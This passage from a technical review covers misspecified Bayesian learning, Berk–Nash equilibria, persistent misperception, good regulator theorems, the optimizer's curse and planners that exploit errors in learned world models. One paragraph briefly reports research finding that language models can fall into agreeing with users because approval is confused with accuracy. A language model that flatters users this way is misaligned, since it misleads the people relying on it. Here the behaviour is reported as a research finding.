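Evidence on the effect of time pressure in other tasks is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI advice, cites an experiment in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI system. Those with less time stayed closer to the system's suggestion. But an experiment on price judgements found no significant effect of time pressure.

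The order of information also affects anchoring. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile. On average, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came before the relevant information, and 68% when it came afterwards. This is expected if the anchor serves as a starting point, because a late anchor arrives after the estimate has begun to form. However, other explanations in which early information gets extra weight predict the same result, so it doesn't specifically support a rule of stopping when further adjustment isn't worth the time.

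Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may also treat the experimenter's number as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a journey takes more than an hour probably thinks an hour is a reasonable guess. If so, part of the bias toward that number comes from what people infer from the question, and more thinking time would not remove that part.

### Giving new evidence too little weight

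The prior can act as a starting point in the same way as an anchor. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, derive what happens if an agent pays for changing its mind. The agent chooses a new belief q to minimise

D(q‖posterior) + λ × D(q‖prior),

where the first term measures the error and the second the amount of computation, with λ as its price. The best compromise turns out to be

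q(h) ∝ P(e | h)^(1/(1+λ)) × P(h).

This is Bayes' rule with the evidence raised to a power of at most 1, so the evidence loses some weight while the prior keeps all of its own. The roomier controller from earlier gave a wet site a 25% probability. Starting from there, a Bayesian moves to 50% after one rainy day. With λ = 1, the controller moves only to 37% and needs a second rainy day to reach 50%.

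Zhu and colleagues compared the rule with results from eight papers in which people saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and judged which of two bags they came from. On average, people raised the evidence to the power 0.47 and the prior to the power 0.90. The exponent for the evidence fits the theory, but the exponent for the prior is slightly too low, since the theory requires exactly 1 and the confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91.

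The small difference between a prior weight of 1 and one of 0.90 has large effects over a long sequence. With a weight of 1, an agent that underweights new evidence learns at about half the speed of a Bayesian but can still become as certain. With a weight of 0.90, it also loses a tenth of its accumulated evidence (measured in log odds) at every step. If people used these weights on the soil probe, where a high reading favours clay by 1.5 to 1, an endless run of high readings would make them no more than 87% sure of clay. That ceiling resembles the effect of limited memory, so limits on computation may not be the only constraint.

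Zhu and Griffiths extended the analysis in the journal version, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2026), and found that its predictions agree with those of several step-by-step models of approximate inference. The rule describes the result that a good approximation method should reach. Applying it directly would not save computation, because an agent would have to know the exact likelihoods. The agent still needs a method, such as an early-stopping sampler, to reach that result.

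Whether an agent is predicted to overestimate or underestimate small probabilities also depends on what demands its computational resources. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* models an agent that infers a coin's probability of heads from a series of tosses. If precise beliefs demand more resources, the agent overestimates small probabilities on average, and its estimate keeps fluctuating because it retains only a limited record of past tosses. If unpredictability demands more resources instead, the agent underestimates small probabilities, and this bias is fixed.

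## Learning when every available model is false

More computing time would remove the bias of an unfinished calculation, but it would not help an agent whose hypotheses are all false. An agent much smaller than its world will often be in that position. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if such an agent keeps updating correctly by Bayes' rule, then under certain conditions its belief ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) states this precisely as the probability inside any region around the best-fitting hypotheses, however narrow, going to 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer sets of hypotheses and found how fast belief concentrates.

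### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a learner watches a fair coin but considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.7, and starts with equal belief in each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2. One head and one tail therefore multiply the odds by 8/7. After 50 of each, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, or roughly 790 to 1, so the learner is about 99.9% sure that the chance of heads is 0.4, when it is actually 0.5.

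KL divergence gives the same answer. The fair coin's divergence is 0.029 bits per flip from the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.126 bits from the 0.7 hypothesis. The expected log-odds in favor of 0.4 grow by the difference, 0.096 bits, on every flip. After 100 flips they have grown by 9.6 bits, which is again a factor of about 790. The prior hardly matters, since a learner that began 99% sure of 0.7 would on average be back to even odds after about 70 flips.

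Luck can delay the outcome. After 100 flips, there is a 14% chance of 56 or more heads, which would leave the learner favouring 0.7. After 1,000 flips, the chance that it still favours 0.7 is about 1 in 3,000.

Learning makes this learner's forecasts worse. Before the first flip, it averages its two hypotheses and gives heads a 55% chance, which is 5 points too high. After a few hundred flips it gives heads a 40% chance, which is 10 points too low, and more data will only make it more confident. Bayes' rule still keeps the learner's total loss close to that of its best single hypothesis. But here a mixture of the two hypotheses predicts better than either one, and updating moves nearly all the weight to one of them.

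The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth need not be the numerically closest one. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and a Bayesian learner considers only two hypotheses, 2% and 20%. The 2% hypothesis is closer, off by 8 percentage points rather than 10, but the learner comes to believe 20% because its divergence is 0.05 bits a day, compared with 0.12 for 2%. KL divergence heavily penalises treating real events as nearly impossible, so a Bayesian who must choose between false hypotheses tends to overrate rare events.

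### Two hypotheses that fit equally badly

Berk also gave an example in which belief never converges. This can happen when several false hypotheses fit equally well. If the learner allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as the fair coin's chance of heads, each head triples the odds for 0.75 and each tail divides them by three. The odds are therefore 3 to the power of heads minus tails, so six more heads than tails gives 729 to 1.

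That lead is a random walk with no tendency to go up or down. After 100 flips, there is a 62% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 flips, the chance is 96%. But the walk always comes back eventually, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that the log-odds in such cases reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values infinitely often. The learner therefore keeps swinging between near-certainty in 0.25 and near-certainty in 0.75. The walk can take a very long time to come back, so someone who checked on the learner would usually find it confident and see no sign of a problem.

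This learner, too, began with a perfect forecast, since the average of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5. Once it is nearly sure of either hypothesis, it loses 0.21 bits per flip. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same kind of coin, with 0.2 and 0.8, and adds that in larger sets of hypotheses, a bad one is much more likely to come out ahead by luck when the set doesn't contain the truth.

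### When the agent's own actions produce the data

A coin falls the same way whatever the learner thinks of it. An agent that acts on its beliefs also affects what it sees next, so the best-fitting hypothesis can change with its behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to this case. For a single agent, they score each hypothesis θ by

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(Q(x)‖Q_θ(x)),

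where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(x) is the true distribution of what follows, and Q_θ(x) is the distribution that θ predicts. An action that the agent never takes has zero weight, so the data put no restriction on what it believes about that action.

A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour together with a belief. Every action the agent takes is the best one given the belief, and the belief gives probability only to the hypotheses with the lowest K for that behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, and that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium.

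Behaviour does not have to settle. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2, which brings in 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, which brings in 20. The monopolist considers only straight demand lines that are flatter than the true one. If it always charges 2, the line that fits its sales predicts 10 units at a price of 10, which would bring in 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits its sales predicts revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so it cuts the price. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges the lower price 35 times out of 36 and believes that both prices bring in about 67.

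### The instructor who learns to criticise

Another of their examples formalises a story that Tversky and Kahneman told in 1973. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances, measured in standard deviations from the average, are independent, and the instructor influences neither. The instructor wants the second performance to be good, but also loses reputation by criticising good work or praising bad work, in proportion to how good or bad it was. The best policy is therefore to praise good work and criticise bad work.

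The instructor does not know about regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The instructor's model is

second performance = first performance + θ + noise,

with one value of θ for criticism and another for praise. Under honest feedback, the students who get criticism averaged 0.80 below the mean, and their next performance is average, so criticism appears to add 0.80. Praise appears to take away 0.80. The instructor responds by criticising some above-average students as well, and this changes the data. If the loss of reputation is twice the size of the misjudged performance, the process runs as follows.

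| Instructor criticises below | Share criticised | Apparent effect of criticism | Apparent effect of praise | Next cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 79% | +0.37 | −1.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.88 | 81% | +0.33 | −1.43 | 0.88 |

The last row is the Berk–Nash equilibrium. Praise now goes only to outstanding performances, which tend to be followed by the largest drops, so praise looks more harmful than it did at the start. The instructor criticises 31% of students for above-average work and gains nothing by it. Esponda and Pouzo show that instructors who care only about performance, and not about honesty, end up never praising anyone.

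Neither more students nor more memory would correct the instructor's belief. The instructor stores two numbers, one for each kind of feedback. A model that predicted the second performance from the feedback alone would also need only two numbers, and both would correctly go to zero. The error comes from the set of hypotheses the instructor considers.

Some false models still lead to the best decision. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax but thinks that the marginal rate (the rate on the next pound earned) is the same at every income. If the worker estimates that rate as the slope of a straight line through past tax bills, the estimate is correct at the income the worker earns, so the worker chooses the best level of effort. A worker who confuses the marginal rate with the average rate works too much. Suppose the tax on an income of z thousand is 0.005z²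 thousand, and effort becomes steadily more tiring. With plausible figures for how tiring it is, the best income might be 50,000, while the second worker earns about 67,000, thinking the marginal rate is 33% when it is 67%.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same reasoning to language models. If a system's model of its users does not separate approval from accuracy, agreeing with users can produce feedback that keeps supporting the same behaviour. They report that the behaviour of six families of language models fits their predictions. This is evidence that the equilibrium describes the behaviour, but it does not show that the systems contain the false model the theory assumes.

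### When a false model survives a rival

In Esponda and Pouzo's theory, the agent never doubts its model. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that only the outside analyst considers that the model might be wrong. A real instructor might hear about regression to the mean, and would then have another explanation to weigh against the false model.

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that uses one model at a time and considers switching to a rival. After each observation, the agent compares the probabilities that the two models gave to everything seen so far. It switches if the rival's probability is more than a fixed multiple of the current model's, called the switching threshold. A model persists if there is some chance that the agent eventually uses it forever.

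The best model in a bad set can still be replaced when the agent considers a better one. If the coin-watcher with 0.4 and 0.7 considers a fair coin as a rival, the rival gains 0.029 bits per flip and passes a threshold of 20 to 1 after about 150 flips. A higher threshold only delays the switch. The instructor's model would fail too. It predicts that a student who performed at −2 and was criticised will next perform at −1.67 on average, when the true average is 0. These errors cancel over all criticised students, but a rival that predicts individual students correctly would still accumulate more evidence.

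Ba proves that a false model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agent's belief exactly matches the outcomes of the actions it takes and can be wrong only about the actions it avoids. There must also be some chance that an agent using the model settles permanently on the equilibrium actions.

The agent's starting beliefs also matter. Let m be the prior probability, within the false model, of the hypotheses that predict perfectly in that equilibrium. By the same reasoning as in the regret guarantee for Bayesian updating, the true model can never be ahead by more than a factor of 1/m while the agent stays in that equilibrium. With a threshold of 20, the true model therefore cannot replace the false one if m is above 5%. Ba proves that the same bound determines whether the false model can persist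 against every competing model.

An earlier version of the paper, Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), uses investors as an example. An investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market stays out of it and sees only the safe returns that every model predicted. An extreme optimist buys shares and gradually finds out what they earn. Extreme pessimism is therefore more likely to last than extreme optimism, if people who stay out of the market learn nothing about it from anyone else.

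A willingness to switch can also hurt an agent that starts with the correct model. If that model has many possible parameter values, its prior is spread thinly over them, and a simple false rival may predict the early data better by chance. If the rival has a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent may never return to the correct model. A high threshold for switching makes this less likely, but it also makes an agent less likely to abandon a false model. Unlike Ba's agent, which looks for a replacement, the agent in Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) keeps its set of models and hedges against the possibility that none of them is true.

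In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), models spread according to their users' payoffs, rather than by fit as in the cases so far. Models that lead to better actions become more common in each generation. A false model can therefore survive against a rival that fits the data better, if the rival's users choose worse actions.

In games between agents, a false belief may be an advantage. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. Two well-informed firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If one firm commits to producing 6, the other's best response is to produce 3, and the committed firm earns 18. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that a belief resembling an illusion of control, in which only one's own choices affect the outcome, can lead an agent to this kind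 of commitment. The belief can do this across different games because the agent still learns from data. The advantage depends on others recognising the commitment and producing less, since two firms that both produced 6 would drive the price to zero.

### A correct model that never reaches the truth

In all these cases the agent's model was false. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, remove that cause. Their agent chooses an action x in each period, within fixed limits, and observes

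y = α + βx + noise.

The agent knows that the relation is a straight line and that the noise is normally distributed with variance 1. It does not know the intercept α or the slope β, but its prior covers every possible pair, and it updates exactly by Bayes' rule on an endless supply of data. Realizability holds, and memory and computation do not constrain the agent.

Suppose a firm spends x on advertising and has average sales of α + βx, where α and β are both 10. Its payoff is sales minus x²/2, so if it maximises this period's payoff, it spends an amount equal to its estimate of the slope β. The firm should spend 10, for an average payoff of 60. If it believes that the intercept is 26 and the slope is 8, it spends 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. True average sales are 10 + 80 = 90, which match its prediction, so it has no reason to change its belief and continues to earn an average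 of 58. This is one of a curve of Berk–Nash equilibria.

The firm cannot detect its mistake from a single spending level, but it could by trying a second. At a spending level of 9, it would expect sales of 98 and get 100 on average. An agent whose estimates keep changing also keeps changing its spending, but it learns the truth only if those changes shrink slowly enough. The gap is the difference between today's action and the average of past actions. Each period adds roughly the square of the gap to the precision of the slope estimate, and the agent learns the slope only if those squares add up without limit. If the gaps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares add up to only about 1.64, so the agent never learns the slope. If the gaps shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, the squares sum to infinity.

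Kaji and colleagues show that the agent's own responses make the gaps shrink too fast. When the gap is small, a surprise in sales says little about the slope, so the estimate hardly moves, and neither does the next action. For the advertiser, the next gap is approximately

gap × (1 + noise / V),

where V is the precision of the slope estimate so far. The multiplier averages 1, but repeated multiplication by such a factor tends towards zero. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one of each turns a gap of 1 into 0.75. The pull weakens as V grows, and most of the proof goes into showing that it still wins.

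The result needs two conditions on the agent's decision rule. Write h(a, b) for the action that the agent would take if it were certain that the intercept was a and the slope b. The rule must be smooth near certainty, and it must satisfy

h_b ≠ h × h_a,

where h_a and h_b are the rates at which the action changes with a and with b. To see what this means, raise the believed slope slightly and lower the believed intercept just enough to leave the predicted outcome at the current action unchanged. Data from that action cannot tell the new belief from the old one. The condition requires the action to change anyway. It holds for the advertiser, whose spending depends on the slope alone, so that h_b is 1 and h_a is 0.

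Where both conditions hold, the agent's estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability 1, for almost every true intercept and slope. The agent can work out in advance, from its own model and rule, that it will end up mistaken. An agent whose rule has hit a limit, such as a firm spending at its budget cap, also fails to learn the slope, simply because its action does not change.

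In a simulation, Kaji and colleagues gave 2,000 advertisers the same prior, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, their estimates had almost stopped changing. Of these firms, 56% overestimated the intercept, crediting too much of their sales to their own baseline and too little to advertising, and 44% did the opposite, with only chance determining which error a firm made. The theorem doesn't give a typical size for the error, and many of the final estimates could be close to the truth. But a second theorem shows that large errors can last. An agent that starts with a sufficiently concentrated belief near one of the false equilibria will probably stay near that equilibrium, even though it has ruled nothing out.

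### The exception for rules that aim at a target

The condition fails, however, for a rule that holds the predicted outcome at a target. Suppose the agent always chooses x so that a + bx = y*. Then h = (y* − a)/b, which gives h_a = −1/b and h_b = −h/b, so h_b equals h × h_a exactly. If a revision to a and b leaves the predicted outcome on target, the agent has no reason to act differently.

An agent that responds less can still learn, because the response was what closed the gaps. Kaji and colleagues study an agent that tries to keep the outcome at zero, when the true intercept is 0 and the true slope is 1. If its prior is concentrated around those values, it will almost certainly learn them completely. It keeps making small corrections towards the target, and their squares sum to infinity. This agent does not get stuck believing that the slope is 2, although the advertiser would.

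A central bank that cares only about hitting its inflation target follows a rule of this kind. But if it also dislikes large movements in its policy instrument, it no longer aims exactly at the target, and the condition holds again except in special cases, such as when average inflation would equal the target without intervention.

### Why a patient agent also stops experimenting

The advertiser looks only at the current period, but the same failure arises when an agent also cares about the future. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), the agent values future payoffs and can experiment whenever the information is worth the current payoff it gives up. The failure remains for every discount factor below 1, that is, for every agent that values next period's payoff even slightly less than this period's.

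A rough calculation for the advertiser shows why. If its slope estimate is off by e, it loses e²/2 in each period. To measure the slope to within about e, it has to vary its spending enough to lose about 1/(2e²) in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent gain is worth 100 times its value per period, so the experiment is worthwhile only if e is above about 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9999, that threshold falls to about 0.1. A more patient agent has reason to tolerate less error, but only an agent that did not discount the future at all would have reason to remove it completely.

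Some strategies, such as Thompson sampling, do learn the truth. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, which in suitable problems eventually leads to the best action. But Kaji and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a strategy with any chance of learning the true slope cannot be the best one for an agent that discounts the future. Such a strategy gives up reward to gather more information than that agent can use.

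These theorems concern a stable, straight-line relation with bell-curve noise, and an agent that sees only the results of its own choices. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion. Within those limits, the theorems show that an error can last without being caused by limited capacity. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the advertiser has no approximation error, because its model contains the truth, and no optimization error, because it finishes every calculation. All of its error is estimation error, which usually fades as data accumulate. Here it persists because new data become too alike to be informative, and a larger memory or a faster processor would not correct the advertiser's mistaken slope.

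## Acting on an inexact model

Agents can act well on inaccurate models. The advertiser with the wrong slope still earned almost the best possible payoff, and the garden controller whose model left out floods chose perfectly until its owner's goal changed. How much inaccuracy an agent can tolerate depends on the range of goals it has to meet.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that a competent agent needs a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the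 same state in the same way.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes less varied by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not among the best regulators. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without changing its outcomes.

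Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns a response to each state, a model of the system. This sense of "model" is much weaker than their title suggests, because the rule need not predict anything. Suppose a garden bed lies under a roof and the controller's valve is stuck shut. The bed is equally dry every day and the plants die, but the controller counts as a good regulator because the outcome never varies. It also counts as a model of the weather, because it assigns a response to each kind of weather, even though the response is always the same.

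In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. He gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model: it receives information in two stages, stores as little as possible from the first, and can be given many different tasks in the second. For example, the controller might read its gauge in the morning and receive its owner's request only in the evening. If any two different beliefs about the weather would call for different actions under at least one possible request, the controller has to store the equivalent of the full Bayesian posterior. But this result requires perfect decisions, which agents with limited resources rarely make.

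In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop that requirement. They prove that if an agent can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently with new sensor readings. But these beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem sets no minimum standard of accuracy.

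### How to read probabilities from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for an agent's performance. The agent can observe every state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of meeting the goal is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance.

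Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the controller has a worn valve that opens on 60% of attempts. To recover this figure, an observer can proceed as follows.

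1. Offer the controller two ways to succeed. It can flash a green light and then have the valve open at most k times in 25 attempts, or flash a red light and then have it open more than k times.
2. Start with k = 0. The valve will almost certainly open at least once, so the controller flashes red.
3. Raise k by one at a time until the controller switches to green. The chance of more than 14 openings is 59%, but the chance of more than 15 is only 42%, so a perfect agent switches at k = 15.
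4. Divide 15 by 25 to get 0.6.

The controller cannot affect how often the valve opens, so its first action shows which count it treats as more likely. Each attempt involves two sub-goals, and the light adds one more, so 25 attempts need a depth of 51. The switching point is less exact because a controller with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the less likely option if that option's chance is at least 90% of the other's.

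With n = 51 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 for P = 0.5. For P = 0.01 it is about 0.021, which is twice the probability itself. A competent agent's relative error may therefore be largest for rare events. If the valve leaks on 1% of attempts, the chance of no leaks in 25 attempts is 78%. A controller asked about leaks would flash green even at k = 0, just as it would if it treated leaks as impossible. On this set of goals, a perfect agent could treat any event with a probability below about 2.7% as impossible without making any worse choices. A leak with a 1% chance each evening would still happen three or four times a year.

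The bound describes the worst case, and it shrinks as goals become deeper. Even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if its failure rate stays below 1 for very deep goals. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

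The theorem shows that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses them to plan. It also assumes that the agent has many goals. An agent with one fixed goal needs only a value-equivalent model, which may be wrong about everything that does not affect that goal.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need even less from a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if each goal must be met in the next state, a perfect agent's choices put no useful limits on any single probability. If heavy watering keeps a bed moist with probability 0.95 and light watering with probability 0.90, the controller waters heavily. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, so an observer can infer only which probability is larger.

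### Agents that randomize or cannot see

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption, but the failure rate must then be below one half. An agent that chose its light by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error for N attempts is at most

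√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − d)/(1 − 2d). For 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.19 for P = 0.5 and 0.087 for P = 0.01. A randomizing agent's implied figure for a rare event could therefore be wrong by almost nine times the true probability.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent cannot fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the real states and have no time limit, so an agent that never knows where it is can still move at random until it happens to make all 25 attempts. Only its first decision matters, and for that it needs to know P. Cifuentes points out that the agent could meet a goal without realising it. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the environment. A penalty for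 slowness might also overturn the result. The extension therefore has little bearing on agents whose goals depend on what they can see.

An agent doesn't have to be good at every complicated goal for its behaviour to contain an accurate model. The either-or goals above combine a huge number of sequences, because 15 openings can occur in any order among 25 attempts. Cifuentes shows in a further theorem that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as "three openings in a row or five failures in a row". With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N for agents that never randomize.

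### Small errors over a long plan

A model that is accurate one step ahead can still be badly wrong about a long plan. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, with a discount factor of γ. Let a be the largest error in the model's predicted reward for one step, and b the largest error in the probability it gives to any set of next states. The model's prediction of a policy's total value is then wrong by at most

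a/(1 − γ) + γb/(1 − γ)².

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The effect of errors about rewards grows in proportion to this horizon, while the effect of errors about what happens next can grow with its square.

Suppose the controller's pump earns one point every evening it works and has a 1% chance each night of breaking down for good. The controller's model leaves out breakdowns, so its one-night forecasts are off by only one percentage point.

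| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Predicted value | True value | Largest error the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 evenings | 10 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 evenings | 100 | 50.3 | 99 |

The model overestimates the pump's value by 9% over the short horizon and predicts twice the true value over the long one. At the long horizon, the simulation lemma's bound is about twice the actual error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tighter bound, which grows less than proportionally with the one-step error.

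*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the squared term as the reason some researchers limit their agents to planning fewer than ten steps ahead in a learned model. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the growth as linear. Both can be right, because the total number of points available also grows with the horizon, so the error limit grows only linearly as a share of that total.

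The 2024 note adds that linear growth is the best one can expect in general, so accumulation alone doesn't explain why learned models have a bad reputation for long plans. It suggests that the one-step errors are often not small in the sense the lemma requires. For example, if a model predicts with certainty that a robot's hand is a millimetre from its true position, it gives the true position a probability of zero. This is the largest possible error by the lemma's measure, even though the prediction looks accurate.

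### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that plan's value, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that the highest estimate is likely to be one that random error has raised.

If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent, bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 units on average. With three options, the average overestimate is 0.85 units. It rises slowly with the number of options, reaching only about 3.8 units for 9,000.

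The general proof takes two steps. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. Since B is worth at least as much as W, and W has the higher estimate,

estimate(W) − value(W) ≥ estimate(W) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B).

The last difference averages zero, so the first must average zero or more.

Clear differences between the options reduce the bias, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows that they reduce it less than first reported. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, an agent picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 units, not 0.22. Errors shared by all the options do less harm. If the controller overestimates the value of every watering schedule by the same amount, its choice does not change.

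Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls unreliable estimates more strongly towards the average. Suppose the true values of watering schedules average 0, with a variance of 1. The controller estimates a value of 3 for a schedule it has barely tested, with an error variance of 4, and a value of 2 for a familiar one, with an error variance of 1. The adjusted values are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the controller should choose the familiar schedule. If every estimate were equally reliable, the adjustment would change only the value the agent expects, not the ranking.

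In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where the agent would get the necessary probabilities. He prefers the option that is good enough under the widest range of errors, an approach related to worst-case decision rules over sets of models.

### Planners that exploit a learned model

The optimizer's curse gets worse if a planner can search for the model's mistakes. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures this in systems that learn to predict the results of actions from images. The cross-entropy method, a common way to plan, tries 300 sequences of actions in the model and keeps the 30 whose predicted results come closest to the goal. It then generates 300 new sequences similar to those 30, and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

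Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in a simulator. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The success rate over 148 problems rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted results kept improving. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some earlier plan had solved.

The damage varied widely between systems. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planning method, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%. More search can also help. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), the final candidates from a small search on a maze task included a working plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored plan worked in only 56.2%. Widening the search without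 changing the scoring raised the success rate.

Tian and colleagues' results for the wall task show how much several remedies helped.

| Remedy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (30 rounds) | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop after the best round | 56% |
| Check the actions against the predicted states | 76% |
| Correct errors in the training data and retrain the model | 82% |

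Stopping early requires knowing when to stop, which cannot be determined from the model's predictions. Limiting the actions lowered success on the other two tasks where the researchers tried it, from 64% to 61% and from 77% to 70%. The more successful check uses a small second network, trained on real transitions, to estimate which action would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalises plans whose actions do not match that estimate. This added at most 3.1% to planning time.

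A common alternative is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from a plan's score when the model's predictions for it seem uncertain. It depends on a reliable sign of uncertainty. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues tried to identify failing plans by how unfamiliar their predicted outcomes looked, and did no better than chance. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like success, so penalizing unfamiliar outcomes would probably have made little difference.

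Another option is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions the planner averages or compares. If four models had independent errors of equal size, averaging them would halve the error, and the planner would overestimate the best-looking of ten equal options by 0.77 units instead of 1.54. But averaging does not remove errors that the models share. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the wall task to position labels that did not match the images in the training data. They did not test ensembles, but models trained on the same faulty labels could all learn the same false shortcut.

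Planners can also stay close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) centres the search on the action that an existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme version on robot-arm tasks from the Metaworld collection. They averaged the 30 most relevant demonstrations and carried out the result without consulting the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the demonstrations.

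The same approach would be a mistake if the model were accurate. Jia and colleagues used each model to check whether a known working solution scored better than the plans the search had tried. On a block-pushing task, it did in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had missed a good plan that the model would have scored higher. There it was better to start the search from demonstrations and use the model to refine them. On Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than the planner's own candidates. The scoring rule was sound on real outcomes but almost no better than chance on predicted ones.

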